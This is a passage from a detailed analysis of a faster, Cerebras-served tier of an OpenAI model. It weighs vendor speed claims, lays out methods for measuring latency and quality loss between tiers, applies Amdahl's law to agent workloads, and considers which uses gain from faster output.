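Two other tests by Cerebras compare Sol with itself, so differences between models don't affect the results. For one, which used questions from the same exam, Cerebras reports that Ultrafast "completed successful work 6.9× faster" than the standard service on matched questions, but doesn't give the date or the reasoning setting.

The other used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic office tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, it covers 44 occupations in nine industries, and the public part contains 220 tasks with outputs such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. On 31 July, Cerebras ran Sol on both services inside Codex at medium reasoning and found that Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast from end to end. This figure coincidentally equals Ultrafast's nominal advantage over Fast mode.

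These two results are much better evidence about the serving system than the race against Fable 5, because they compared the same model on both tiers and, at least in the GDPval test, used the same agent. They still measure the whole service, including the time Codex spends opening files and running programs, which faster decoding doesn't shorten. That is one reason both figures are well below 14. Standard may also have been running faster than 54 tokens per second when Cerebras tested it, or Ultrafast may have been running slower than 750.

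Cerebras also counted only "matched" questions from the exam and a "quality-matched" sample of GDPval tasks, presumably to avoid rewarding a service for finishing a bad answer quickly. That's sensible, but it leaves out tasks on which the two runs differed, and those may well be the longer and harder ones. Cerebras also doesn't say how many tasks remained or how widely the gains varied between them. An average speedup of 5.6 times could include some tasks that ran ten times as fast and others that ran only twice as fast.

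The exam results suggest that the race against Fable 5 was less unfair than its design made it seem. If the factor of 6.9 applied to all 2,500 questions, Sol on Standard would have needed about 77 hours, almost exactly as long as Fable 5, and the serving system would account for nearly all of the sevenfold difference. This estimate is rough because it extends a result for selected questions to the full set, and it holds only for this exam. On the coding tasks where Sol was already more than twice as fast as Fable 5, moving it to Ultrafast would widen the gap further.

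### "11 times Fable 5" and "5 times Opus 4.8 Fast"

Cerebras also says that Sol on Ultrafast generates output 11 times as fast as Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Fast mode. These comparisons use the speeds that Artificial Analysis reported for the Claude models.

The arithmetic is sound. In early August, a week before the preview, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* listed speeds of 69.1 to 72.6 tokens per second, depending on the provider, and 750 tokens per second is 10.3 to 10.9 times as fast. Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist* advertises an output speed 2.5 times the standard one. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* put the standard speed at 63 tokens per second, which implies about 158 in Fast mode, and 750 is 4.8 times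 that.

OpenAI and Cerebras announced 750 tokens per second as Sol's maximum speed on Ultrafast, whereas the Fable 5 speeds are medians that an outside tester collected over three days. Comparing a maximum with medians favours Sol. If Sol typically ran at 500 tokens per second on Ultrafast, it would be about seven times as fast as Fable 5.

Tokens per second also doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs. In the August tests, Fable 5 took 127 to 169 seconds to produce its first answer token, mainly because it reasoned at length first. At the same output speed, a model that reasoned half as much would answer in roughly half the time. The size of a token can also differ, because each company divides text in its own way. This doesn't affect the August comparison, because Artificial Analysis counted tokens the same way for every provider until November. Since then, it has relied on each provider's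 own count.

### Measuring one's own traffic

A customer with access to Ultrafast can answer most of these questions in about a week. The procedure below draws on methods from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and on SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions.

1. **Choose the requests.** Take real requests from the application and group them by prompt length: around 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, plus the longest that the application sends. Send the same requests to every tier under consideration, with the same model, reasoning setting, tools and type of connection.

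2. **Control the cache.** A provider can skip much of the reading when it has recently seen the same prompt, so a repeated test will look too fast. Put a unique marker at the very start of each test conversation. For agents, leave the later turns alone, since in normal use they do benefit from the cache.

3. **Mix the order and spread the hours.** Epoch AI shuffled short and long prompts within each round so that a busy spell would not affect only one kind. The same applies to tiers: alternate between them instead of testing Standard in the morning and Ultrafast at night. Run a round at least every six hours for a week, with extra rounds at the application's own peak. Send as many requests at once as the application normally would.

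4. **Log every response.** Switch on streaming, which delivers the answer as the model writes it, and record when the request left, when the first answer text arrived and when the last token arrived. Keep the counts of input, cached, reasoning and total output tokens, the time spent in tools, and any errors or retries. Save the `service_tier` field too. OpenAI explains in *Fast mode* that it may serve some Fast requests at Standard speed when a customer's traffic grows too quickly, and this field shows which tier handled the request.

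5. **Calculate output speed with care.** The total token count includes hidden reasoning, which the model wrote before the first visible token. Dividing that total by the time after the first visible token would give Standard Sol nearly 2,000 tokens per second on the October figures. Either divide the visible tokens by the visible writing time, or divide all the tokens by the full duration of the request.

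6. **Report the slow cases.** For time to first answer token and end-to-end time, give the median and the 95th percentile, the value that only one request in 20 exceeds. For output speed the bad end is the low one, so give the median and the 5th percentile. Do this separately for each prompt length, and for peak and quiet hours. With 200 requests in a group, only ten lie beyond the 95th percentile, which is about the fewest that make it worth reporting. Report failed requests separately, since leaving them out flatters an overloaded service.

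7. **Compare task by task.** Divide each task's end-to-end time on the current tier by its time on Ultrafast, and report the median and spread of those ratios. Check the token counts alongside them. The same model can write 4,000 tokens on one attempt and 7,000 on the next, so run each task several times before crediting the chips with the difference.

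## Checking that the fast version is the same model

These speed comparisons assume that both tiers run the same model. That needs checking because distillation and quantization, two common ways to speed up a model, also tend to make it slightly worse. Cerebras says it used neither. It wrote on 27 August that Sol has the same architecture, weights, precision, context configuration and reasoning settings on its hardware as on OpenAI's standard endpoint, which handles ordinary API requests.

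Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model generates text faster but is usually less capable. Quantization keeps the same model but stores its numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Each Cerebras wafer has so little memory that the company has an unusually strong reason to quantize Sol, which would then need fewer wafers.

Compression typically reduces accuracy only slightly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed versions of open models with the originals on up to 25,282 questions. Four-bit versions of two models lost 1.7 and 0.9 percentage points, while storing weights as 8-bit floating-point numbers caused no detectable loss. A small Llama model lost 2.6 points after distillation and pruning (removing some of the weights).

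A service can also lose quality when the model's weights are unchanged. Kübler and colleagues kept a Llama model's weights the same but used eight bits for the KV cache and the calculations that read it, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Cerebras may well include the cache when it says "precision", but cache space is scarce on its wafers, so customers should ask whether the cache is stored at lower precision.

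OpenAI has said less than Cerebras. In its announcement, OpenAI says Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol and offers "the intelligence of Sol", but doesn't mention weights, precision or quality tests. It was more explicit about Fast mode, promising no change in intelligence. Anthropic likewise says its fast mode uses the same model, with the same quality.

The claim that the fast version uses the same weights as Sol is probably true, although nobody outside OpenAI and Cerebras appears to have checked it. OpenAI sells the tier under Sol's name, and it was open about Codex-Spark, the small model it released in February, which OpenAI's *Speed* describes as "less-capable". If Cerebras misdescribed OpenAI's flagship model, OpenAI would almost certainly notice. Using the same weights would not by itself prove that the answers are equally good.

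### Why the same weights can give different answers

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two identical requests to the same tier therefore rarely return the same text. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the text can still vary because computers round numbers.

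*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. The format has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

A processor adds up thousands of numbers at every step, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result because of rounding. That order depends on how the processor divides the work, and a wafer with 900,000 cores will almost certainly divide it differently from a group of GPUs. The small differences can change which token the model picks when two tokens have close probabilities. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a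 different setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead and generated the rest of its answer from there.

The order of addition can even change on a single machine. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports that the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the machine processes it alone or in a batch.

The 2026 paper attributes this to software that changes the order in which it adds numbers depending on the batch size. Standard can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference in wording between Standard and Ultrafast doesn't prove that they are different models.

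Rounding can also change test scores, but mostly at random. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was nine points on a short set of contest problems and one point on a set of 500, so much of the larger variation comes from the test being short. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found no numerical shortcut that consistently raised or lowered scores.

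Faulty or badly configured serving software can do much more damage. Pape and colleagues ran the same weights on the same type of GPU with six software packages, and one small model's score on school mathematics ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Ollama, the package with the lowest score, added an extra token to the start of each prompt and penalised repetition, which hurts a model that reasons step by step. Switching off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. Kübler and colleagues saw a four-bit Llama model's score fall from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the serving software.

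Sol needs different low-level software on a Cerebras wafer than on GPUs. Even if everything Cerebras says about the weights is true, a bug in that software is the most likely reason Ultrafast would be worse than Standard.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that the output of 11 differed detectably from that of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have.

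### What the published tests show

Cerebras offers three pieces of evidence on quality, but none measures whether Sol performs worse on Ultrafast than on Standard. Its claim of "comparable accuracy" on Humanity's Last Exam compares Sol on Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5. If Sol on Standard scored three points higher than Fable 5 and lost three points on Ultrafast, it would match Fable 5.

The second is the 5.6-fold speedup on what Cerebras calls a "quality-matched sample" of GDPval tasks. Suppose Standard did 150 tasks acceptably and Ultrafast did only 130 of those. A sample restricted to those 130 would show no difference in quality, because it would leave out the 20 tasks that Ultrafast failed. The same applies to the "matched questions" from Humanity's Last Exam.

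The third looks more useful. On 13 August, Cerebras said that Ultrafast achieved the GDPval speedup "with no quality degradation". But Cerebras didn't publish scores for either tier, the number of tasks or how they were graded. Since it later said the same 5.6-fold speedup came from the quality-matched sample, it may have meant only that the outputs for the tasks it timed were equally good on both tiers.

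### Measuring a loss of quality

A customer can measure the loss by running the same tasks on both tiers. The customer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say two percentage points, because it is tempting to accept whatever the test shows.

If Sol got about half the questions right on a 2,500-question test, the size of Humanity's Last Exam, and the two runs were independent, each score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,500), or one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between the scores would be √2 times as large, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, or about ±2.8 points. The test would therefore probably miss the loss from four-bit weights.

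Comparing the tiers question by question narrows the margin at no extra cost. Hard questions are hard for both tiers, so much of the variation cancels out. Only questions that one tier gets right and the other gets wrong count towards the difference. From the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive for two equally good versions:

margin = 1.96 × √(share of questions with different results ÷ number of questions)

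That share depends on what the customer is comparing. Kübler and colleagues use 10% as a typical figure for a model and its compressed version, and they measured 2.7% when they moved a model to another type of GPU at temperature zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that implies about 25% for pairs of different models at this accuracy.

| Comparison | Questions with different results | Margin for 2,500 questions |
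|---|---|---|
| Two independent runs | 50% | ±2.8 points |
| Two different models | 25% | ±2.0 points |
| A model and its compressed version | 10% | ±1.2 points |
| One model on two types of GPU | 2.7% | ±0.6 points |

Sol's share is probably higher than the one in the last row, because Sol reasons at length and normally samples at random. Running Standard twice measures Sol's share with no change of tier. Averaging four runs per question on each tier halves the margin if the tiers are the same model, because only run-to-run variation then separates them.

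Suppose the tiers differ on 250 of the 2,500 questions, with Standard alone right on 145 and Ultrafast alone right on 105. Ultrafast is 1.6 points worse, well within the ±2.8-point margin of error of an unpaired comparison. But if the tiers were equally good, each of the 250 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this bad for Ultrafast would happen less than 1% of the time. This is the one-sided McNemar test that Kübler and colleagues recommend. They also found that a model can differ from the original on many questions without being less accurate. One 8-bit model in their tests differed on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy.

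Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the tiers are equal. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) makes this point about small gaps between models. The customer should instead compare the worst plausible loss with the limit. If Ultrafast scores 0.5 points lower with a margin of ±1.2, the loss could be 1.7 points, which is within a two-point limit. With a margin of ±2.8, the loss could be 3.3 points, so the test can't show whether Ultrafast is within the limit.

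By Kotawala's formula, a company would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss, if the two versions' results differ on 10% of them. Detecting a one-point loss would take about 7,800. Most companies don't have that many graded tasks, and with 200, the margin of error would be ±4.4 points. With the 220 public GDPval tasks, it would be ±5.9 points if graders marked each one pass or fail and the results differed on a fifth of them.

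Testers can save money by dropping questions whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 gave the same result every time. Leaving those out removed nearly half the work and kept more than 85% of the questions on which compressed versions of the model differed from the original.

The two runs should use the same model version, prompts, tools, reasoning setting and output limit, and the graders shouldn't know which tier produced which answer. Time limits can skew the comparison, because a faster tier gets more done in the same time and could score higher with identical weights. Long prompts should be compared separately, since the two kinds of hardware differ most in memory.

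As with speed, it is probably too late to run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras's statement about weights and precision doesn't cover the newer models that OpenAI now lists for Ultrafast.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Statistical tests can also check for a change in the model without grading any answers. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only text from the two services. It counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If both services run the same model, a Standard response should resemble an Ultrafast response as closely as it resembles another Standard response. In their main trials, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten responses per prompt, and compared up to 50 tokens per response.

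The tester shuffles the "Standard" and "Ultrafast" labels many times and recalculates the gap each time to judge whether the original gap is larger than chance would produce. Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked, and its median detection rate was 77.4%. Their audits of commercial services cost less than a dollar each.

This approach suits Sol because the customer can use Standard as the reference and doesn't need the weights. The test was poor at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, which helps here because harmless rounding is unlikely to trigger it. The choice of prompts matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a related test could detect a four-bit version of a very small model on prompts with many plausible answers, but not on prompts with few.

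A positive result doesn't prove that a provider has swapped or compressed the model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) list innocent causes, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden default instructions. When they adjusted the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate such variations, it failed to detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. Their own method did better, but it requires running the original weights, which Sol's customers don't have. Customers comparing two tiers of one API have fewer innocent differences to allow for, because they can keep most settings the same.

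A positive result also doesn't mean that the answers are worse. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference in text correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on coding problems. A customer who gets a positive result should ask OpenAI what differs between the tiers, and use the paired scores to decide whether the difference matters.

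## Estimating the time saved on a whole job

Even if both tiers give equally good answers, writing them 14 times as fast doesn't finish a job 14 times sooner. When OpenAI compared Codex-Spark with the full-size GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it estimated the length of a task by adding four parts:

time = output tokens ÷ output speed + prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + tool time + network time

OpenAI markets Ultrafast as speeding up the first part. It doesn't shorten the time taken by test suites, database queries or network requests, or the time a person needs to read a result or approve the next step. The estimates below also assume that prompt reading takes as long as before, because there is no published figure for it.

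### Amdahl's law

A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent writing, s is the factor by which writing speeds up, and S is the factor by which the whole job speeds up. If writing takes half the time and becomes 14 times as fast, the job finishes 1.9 times as fast. Even instant writing would only double the job's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. In general, S cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

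The formula also works backwards:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ S) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ s)

With s = 14, the 5.6-fold gain that Cerebras measured on office tasks implies that Sol spent about 88% of the Standard time writing. The 6.9-fold gain on exam questions implies about 92%. A high share is plausible for the exam, where Cerebras says inference dominates the work. It is a little surprising for the office tasks, although an agent makes spreadsheets and slide decks largely by writing code.

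These percentages assume that Ultrafast wrote 14 times as fast as Standard throughout, that Sol wrote the same number of tokens on both tiers, and that everything else took the same time. If Standard was writing at 65 tokens per second, as the late-August data suggest, s was about 11.5 and the percentages rise to 90% and 94%.

Cerebras adds that at 6.9 times the speed, an hour-long task takes just under nine minutes. That holds only for tasks that spend as large a share of their time generating text as the exam did. The CS-5 is planned to generate 5,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times Ultrafast's speed, but by the same formula the office tasks would run only about 1.4 times as fast as they do on Ultrafast.

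### An agent that uses many tools

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fix a bug. In each step it writes 400 tokens and then waits six seconds for a tool. It writes 16,000 tokens in all, which take 299 seconds on Standard (at the implied 53.6 tokens per second) and 21 seconds on Ultrafast. The tools take 240 seconds on either tier.

| Case | Standard | Ultrafast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 539 s | 261 s | 2.1 times |
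| Tool time halved | 419 s | 141 s | 3.0 times |
| With a 3.1-second wait before each response | 663 s | 385 s | 1.7 times |
| With Standard at 102 tokens per second | 397 s | 261 s | 1.5 times |

Ultrafast saves more than four and a half minutes, but the job is only about twice as fast, and tools take 92% of the remaining time. Halving the tool time saves two minutes on either tier, which is 22% of the job on Standard and 46% on Ultrafast. Switching from Standard to Ultrafast and halving the tool time cuts the job from 539 seconds to 141, making it 3.8 times as fast.

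The last row uses the Standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured in October. Ultrafast completes the same job only 1.5 times as fast as that baseline.

### Where agents spend their time

The example is reasonably close to real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran in Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Codex wrote an average of 415 tokens per step. Across both agents, tools took an average of 16.8 seconds per step, but the median was 0.1 seconds.

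Tools took 60% of the total time developers spent waiting for an agent to finish a request, and the model took 41% (the two overlap slightly). By Amdahl's law, if the model wrote 14 times as fast, the whole collection of requests would finish at most 1.6 times as fast. The gain on a typical request could be much larger, because the median request involved 28.8 seconds of model time and only 0.3 seconds of tool time. The difference comes from the 4% of tool calls that ran longer than a minute, which took up 85% of all tool time.

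The typical request would speed up by far less than the full factor of 14, because model time includes the wait before the first token. Agents write in short bursts, so this wait can take as long as the writing. Zhu and colleagues estimate it at 3.1 seconds per step in Codex. At the median speed they measured, 61.3 tokens per second, Codex needed another three seconds to write the median response of 184 tokens. Ultrafast would cut those three seconds to a quarter of a second but wouldn't shorten the wait, so the step would be 1.8 times as fast, not counting the time tools take to run.

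Benchmarks usually show the model taking a larger share of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with small open models on five sets of tasks. The model took 71–98% of the time, and at least 91% of that was writing when the server cached earlier parts of the conversation. However, in one of their tests the model wrote only about 30 tokens per second. An agent that spends 71% of its time writing at that speed would spend about 58% at Standard's 54 tokens per second. Because the percentage changes with writing speed, times in seconds are safer to carry from one system to another.

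The share of time spent on tools also varies widely between similar jobs. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 long software projects and found that tools took 3.6% of the time on one and 74% on another. If the model spent the rest of the time writing, a 14-fold increase in writing speed would make the first project 9.5 times as fast and the second 1.3 times as fast. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16–37% of the time across three sets of tasks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13–48%, plus up to 9% for the software that runs the agent.

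Some jobs spend most of their time on work outside the model. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, and the model took 40–45%. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), parts other than the model dominated five of ten applications, and in one of them running experiments took 90% of the time. OpenAI suggested in its August announcement that Ultrafast could turn overnight research into an interactive session. If experiments fill 90% of a ten-hour night, though, faster writing saves less than an hour. The suggestion is much more realistic if most of the night is spent reading and summarising documents.

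A general figure is of little use because the share of time spent on model calls can differ widely, even between agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that calls to the model for planning and reflection took 76–96% of the time for one such agent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for another.

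Zhu and colleagues found that 92% of session time was spent waiting for the user, mostly because developers left sessions open for hours or days. When they capped each pause at an hour, the user's share was still 64% and the model's was 14.5%. On the capped figures, Ultrafast would end a working session about 13% sooner. The speed can still be worthwhile, since a developer may care more about the half-minute spent watching the agent than about the length of the whole session.

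### Shortening the other delays

Much of OpenAI's work on these delays dates from the launch of Codex-Spark. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that when models were slower, the time OpenAI's servers spent checking and preparing each request was hard to notice. With Codex-Spark, users had to wait for ordinary processors before they could use the fast ones.

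The engineers first removed unnecessary network calls and sped up the safety checks, which cut the time to first token by close to 45%. The servers were still treating every step of an agent's work as a new request and processing the whole conversation again. The engineers then introduced a persistent connection (a WebSocket), which lets the server keep the conversation in memory while the agent sends only what is new, such as the latest tool result. OpenAI reported 30% less overhead per token, in addition to the savings per round trip and in the time to first token.

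Yu and Nathan report that the combined effect was to make agent loops 40% faster from end to end. OpenAI's developer guide, *WebSocket Mode*, gives "up to roughly 40%" for jobs with 20 or more tool calls. Neither source breaks the saving down by model, but it should be a larger share of the total time on a faster one. In the 40-step example, cutting the wait before each response by one second saves 40 seconds, which is 6% of the Standard job's time with waits included and 10% of the Ultrafast job's. Codex already sends most of its traffic through WebSocket mode, but a company with its own agent has to check that its software does too.

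Prompt caching shortens the time a model spends reading a prompt, but only when the prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. OpenAI says this shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long for GPT-5.6. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a test of web research agents using models from three providers, found that caching improved the time to first token by 13–31%.

Most coding agents already get this benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. For Codex, the figure fell to 78% when a new user message started the step, because the user had often been away long enough for the server to discard the cached tokens. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a new minimum storage time of 30 minutes, and nine in ten of the users' pauses were shorter than 21 minutes. Customers should still compare cached-token counts on the two tiers,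 because the wafers have little memory.

Running tools in parallel saves less time than one might expect because an agent usually needs one result before it can decide what to do next. *SPORK* reports that 15–25% of calls on two benchmarks could run alongside the previous one. In long coding runs by Claude and Codex, Yu and colleagues found that tools took an average of 9,315 seconds and that parallel calls saved only 54 of those seconds.

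Larger savings require a change in how the agent works. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature that lets the model write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the combined result. The program can run tools at the same time if they don't depend on each other. If one 400-token program replaced ten of the 40 steps and ran their tools together, the Ultrafast job would take 59 seconds less. OpenAI recommends this feature for predictable work, such as collecting and filtering records, and advises against it when each result needs fresh judgment from the model. A newer feature, described in OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, lets the model do other work while a tool runs, but it requires GPT-6 Astra or later.

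Yu and colleagues went further and started tools before the agent asked for them. A small model predicts the agent's next tool call, and the system runs it in an isolated copy of the files. The agent receives the result only if it then makes the same call and nothing the call depended on has changed. This made jobs 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks. The gain might be smaller on Ultrafast, because some of it comes from running tools while the main model is still writing.

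For coding agents, the test suite is often the best place to start saving time. *AgentCgroup* breaks down tool time for two models, Anthropic's small Haiku and the open model GLM. Its combined figures imply that tests took about 59% of Haiku's tool time and 44% of GLM's. To halve Haiku's total tool time, the test suite would have to finish about 6.5 times as fast, perhaps by running only the tests that a change affects. Even instant tests would not halve GLM's tool time. Keeping a prepared container ready would also remove much of the start-up time.

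### Making the estimate from logs

A company can use its finished jobs to estimate how much time Ultrafast would save before it has access. Codex and Claude Code both save timestamps and token counts by default. The method for separating time spent waiting from time spent writing comes from Zhu and colleagues.

1. Take at least 50 finished jobs of the kind that might move to Ultrafast, including the slow and failed ones. For every step, find the time when the last input arrived (a user message or tool result), the time when reasoning ended and the time of the last output.

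2. Work out the output speed by dividing the visible tokens by the time between the end of reasoning and the last output. Add up the tokens and times of many steps before dividing, because a single short response gives an unreliable speed.

3. Divide all output tokens, including hidden reasoning, by that speed. The result is the writing time. Subtract it from the total time between each input's arrival and the last output, and what remains is the waiting time for the network, the queue and prompt reading.

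4. Add up the tool time, counting calls that overlap only once. Separate the time a tool actually ran from the time around it, which Codex logs allow. That extra time was 19% of tool time in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, who suspect that waiting for approval causes the longest delays. List pauses for human decisions separately, and leave out the hours when nobody was working on the job.

5. Calculate the new length of each job as output tokens ÷ Ultrafast speed + waiting time + tool time + human time. Use 750 tokens per second for the best case and something like 500 for a cautious one. In the 40-step example the difference is only 11 seconds, so a company with tool-heavy jobs needn't worry much about the exact speed.

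6. Compare the old and new lengths job by job, as in a speed test. Report the total hours saved as well as the median gain, since a few jobs with very slow tools can dominate the total while hardly affecting the median.

7. Repeat the calculation with half the tool time, on both tiers. If faster tools on Standard save nearly as much as Ultrafast does, fix the tools first.

8. Once access is available, check the estimate against a timed comparison of the two tiers. If the gain is smaller than expected, look for longer waits before the first token as well as slower writing.

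## Choosing work for the fast mode and keeping people in charge of it

A company that has made this estimate knows how many minutes Ultrafast would save, but not whether anyone needs the extra time. Finishing a report at one in the morning instead of three doesn't help someone who reads it at nine. The faster mode is useful when a person is waiting, a deadline is close, or the situation is changing while the model works.

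### What is waiting in each of OpenAI's five uses

Of the five uses that OpenAI named in August, incident response has the clearest need for speed. During an outage, customers can't use the service and the evidence changes while engineers study it. What an agent finds in one log also determines where it looks next, so the delays from each step add up. However, much of this work is reading long logs, and Ultrafast mainly speeds up writing.

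Financial research and security also involve changing situations. An analyst reading a company's results competes with other analysts, and a security team has to stop an intruder before the damage spreads. An answer in four seconds instead of a minute can matter a lot to either. Automated trading firms react in far less than a second, which is too fast for any tier of Sol. Payment screening has to finish within a few seconds, but it is often a simple decision that a smaller model could make.

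In customer support by voice, the caller waits in silence while the model writes whatever it needs before speaking. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and database queries, that takes about 19 seconds on Standard and 1.3 on Ultrafast. For a question that needs no such preparation, the caller would hardly notice the difference, because people speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second, and even Standard writes 16 times as fast.

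An online shopper is waiting too, and can leave at any moment. But product questions and stock checks, two of OpenAI's examples, mostly need a quick lookup rather than a top model. Checkout problems that take several steps to resolve are better candidates for the fast mode.

In live research, the delay interrupts a researcher's train of thought, though faster writing helps only if the experiments themselves are short.

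Overnight batch jobs gain the least from Ultrafast mode. A company that summarises the day's calls or labels an archive needs enough total capacity to finish by morning, and the speed of each response is irrelevant. The same is true of a code change that will wait until the next day for review.

### What early users report

The technology site tbreak lists four companies in the preview: Jane Street, Podium, Basis and Rogo. Podium makes communication software for local businesses, Basis makes AI agents for accountants, and Rogo makes them for financial firms. Crepezzi, at Jane Street, said the speed lets developers work with more focus.

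OpenAI's engineers are the most enthusiastic documented users of Ultrafast. In August the company said that engineers using it in an outage "remain responsible for judgment and deployment". OpenAI's *How Ultrafast cut incident investigation from hours to minutes at OpenAI* reports that by 26 October it was their default for incident response, and they were using it to check several possible causes at once.

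The October account may describe a slower service than the August one. 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a Chinese news report on October's releases, puts GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast in Codex at up to 300 tokens per second, eight times the standard speed there. An eightfold increase in writing speed probably couldn't cut hours to minutes by itself, so some of the gain may come simply from using an agent.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that AI is superhuman at observing logs but still struggles to tell a cause from a correlation. A faster model with that weakness reaches a plausible but wrong diagnosis sooner, which makes the engineers' judgment more important.

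OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments at night and read the results in the morning. In August, the company said that with Ultrafast "we see this loop tightening" to allow several rounds in a working day. This statement is closer to an expectation than a result, and OpenAI didn't say how many experiments its researchers ran before and after. Cerebras quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now gets the result before he can turn to something else.

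The sellers chose all of these testimonials about Ultrafast, and several come from their own employees. No customer appears to have published an independent account of using Sol on Ultrafast. The closest is Willison's February trial of the smaller Codex-Spark.

Independent evidence on waiting comes from other tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR examined screen recordings of 44 programming tasks. Developers using AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output, so instant answers would have saved them about 4% at most. The figure is a poor guide to 2026 because agents now work for much longer at a stretch, but it does show how a few memorable waits can seem to take up more time than they do.

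### Other ways to shorten the same wait

Ultrafast costs more per token than Standard, so a buyer should first consider what else would bring the answer sooner.

A smaller model is the better choice when it does the job well enough. Luna's gap to Sol varies widely by task, so a company can only tell whether Luna is good enough by testing it on its own work. OpenAI now has a service for simple choices, the Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. The customer supplies a question and a fixed set of options, and the model picks one. 凤凰网 reports that this is about ten times as fast as OpenAI's usual interface and suits sorting, routing and setting priorities. It could also work alongside Ultrafast by picking out the few requests that need the larger model.

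Several slower agents are better when the work divides into independent parts. If a company wants 3,000-token summaries of 1,000 documents, one Ultrafast stream would write them in 67 minutes, and so would 14 Standard streams running side by side. Cerebras itself recommends Standard for "parallelizing commodity tasks". Parallel agents don't help when each step depends on the one before, as in tracing a fault. Someone also has to keep track of them all, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers often run agents in concurrent sessions.

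A customer can also use the speed to get more reasoning in the same wait. In 15 seconds, Standard generates about 800 tokens and Ultrafast 11,250. Sol averaged roughly 9,200 hidden tokens at its max setting, which only Ultrafast can generate in that time. This is the best use of the speed when a wrong answer does much more harm than a slow one, for example when an engineer has to decide which system to shut down. The extra tokens could also go toward a second attempt or a check of the first. They may add nothing on easy questions, so the customer should compare scores at different reasoning settings before assuming that more reasoning helps.

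Users can also wait for the default mode to get faster. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said in an interview that OpenAI's ordinary speed had risen by about 60% in three months. He expects Ultrafast's speed to be close to the default within one or two years, according to 许, in *OpenAI高管预判* (2026). Sottiaux works for the company that sells the service, but his 60% figure is close to the rise in Standard's speed between late August and late October.

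### How far the output exceeds reading speed

The psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies in 2019 and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, the tiers compare with that as follows:

| Service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
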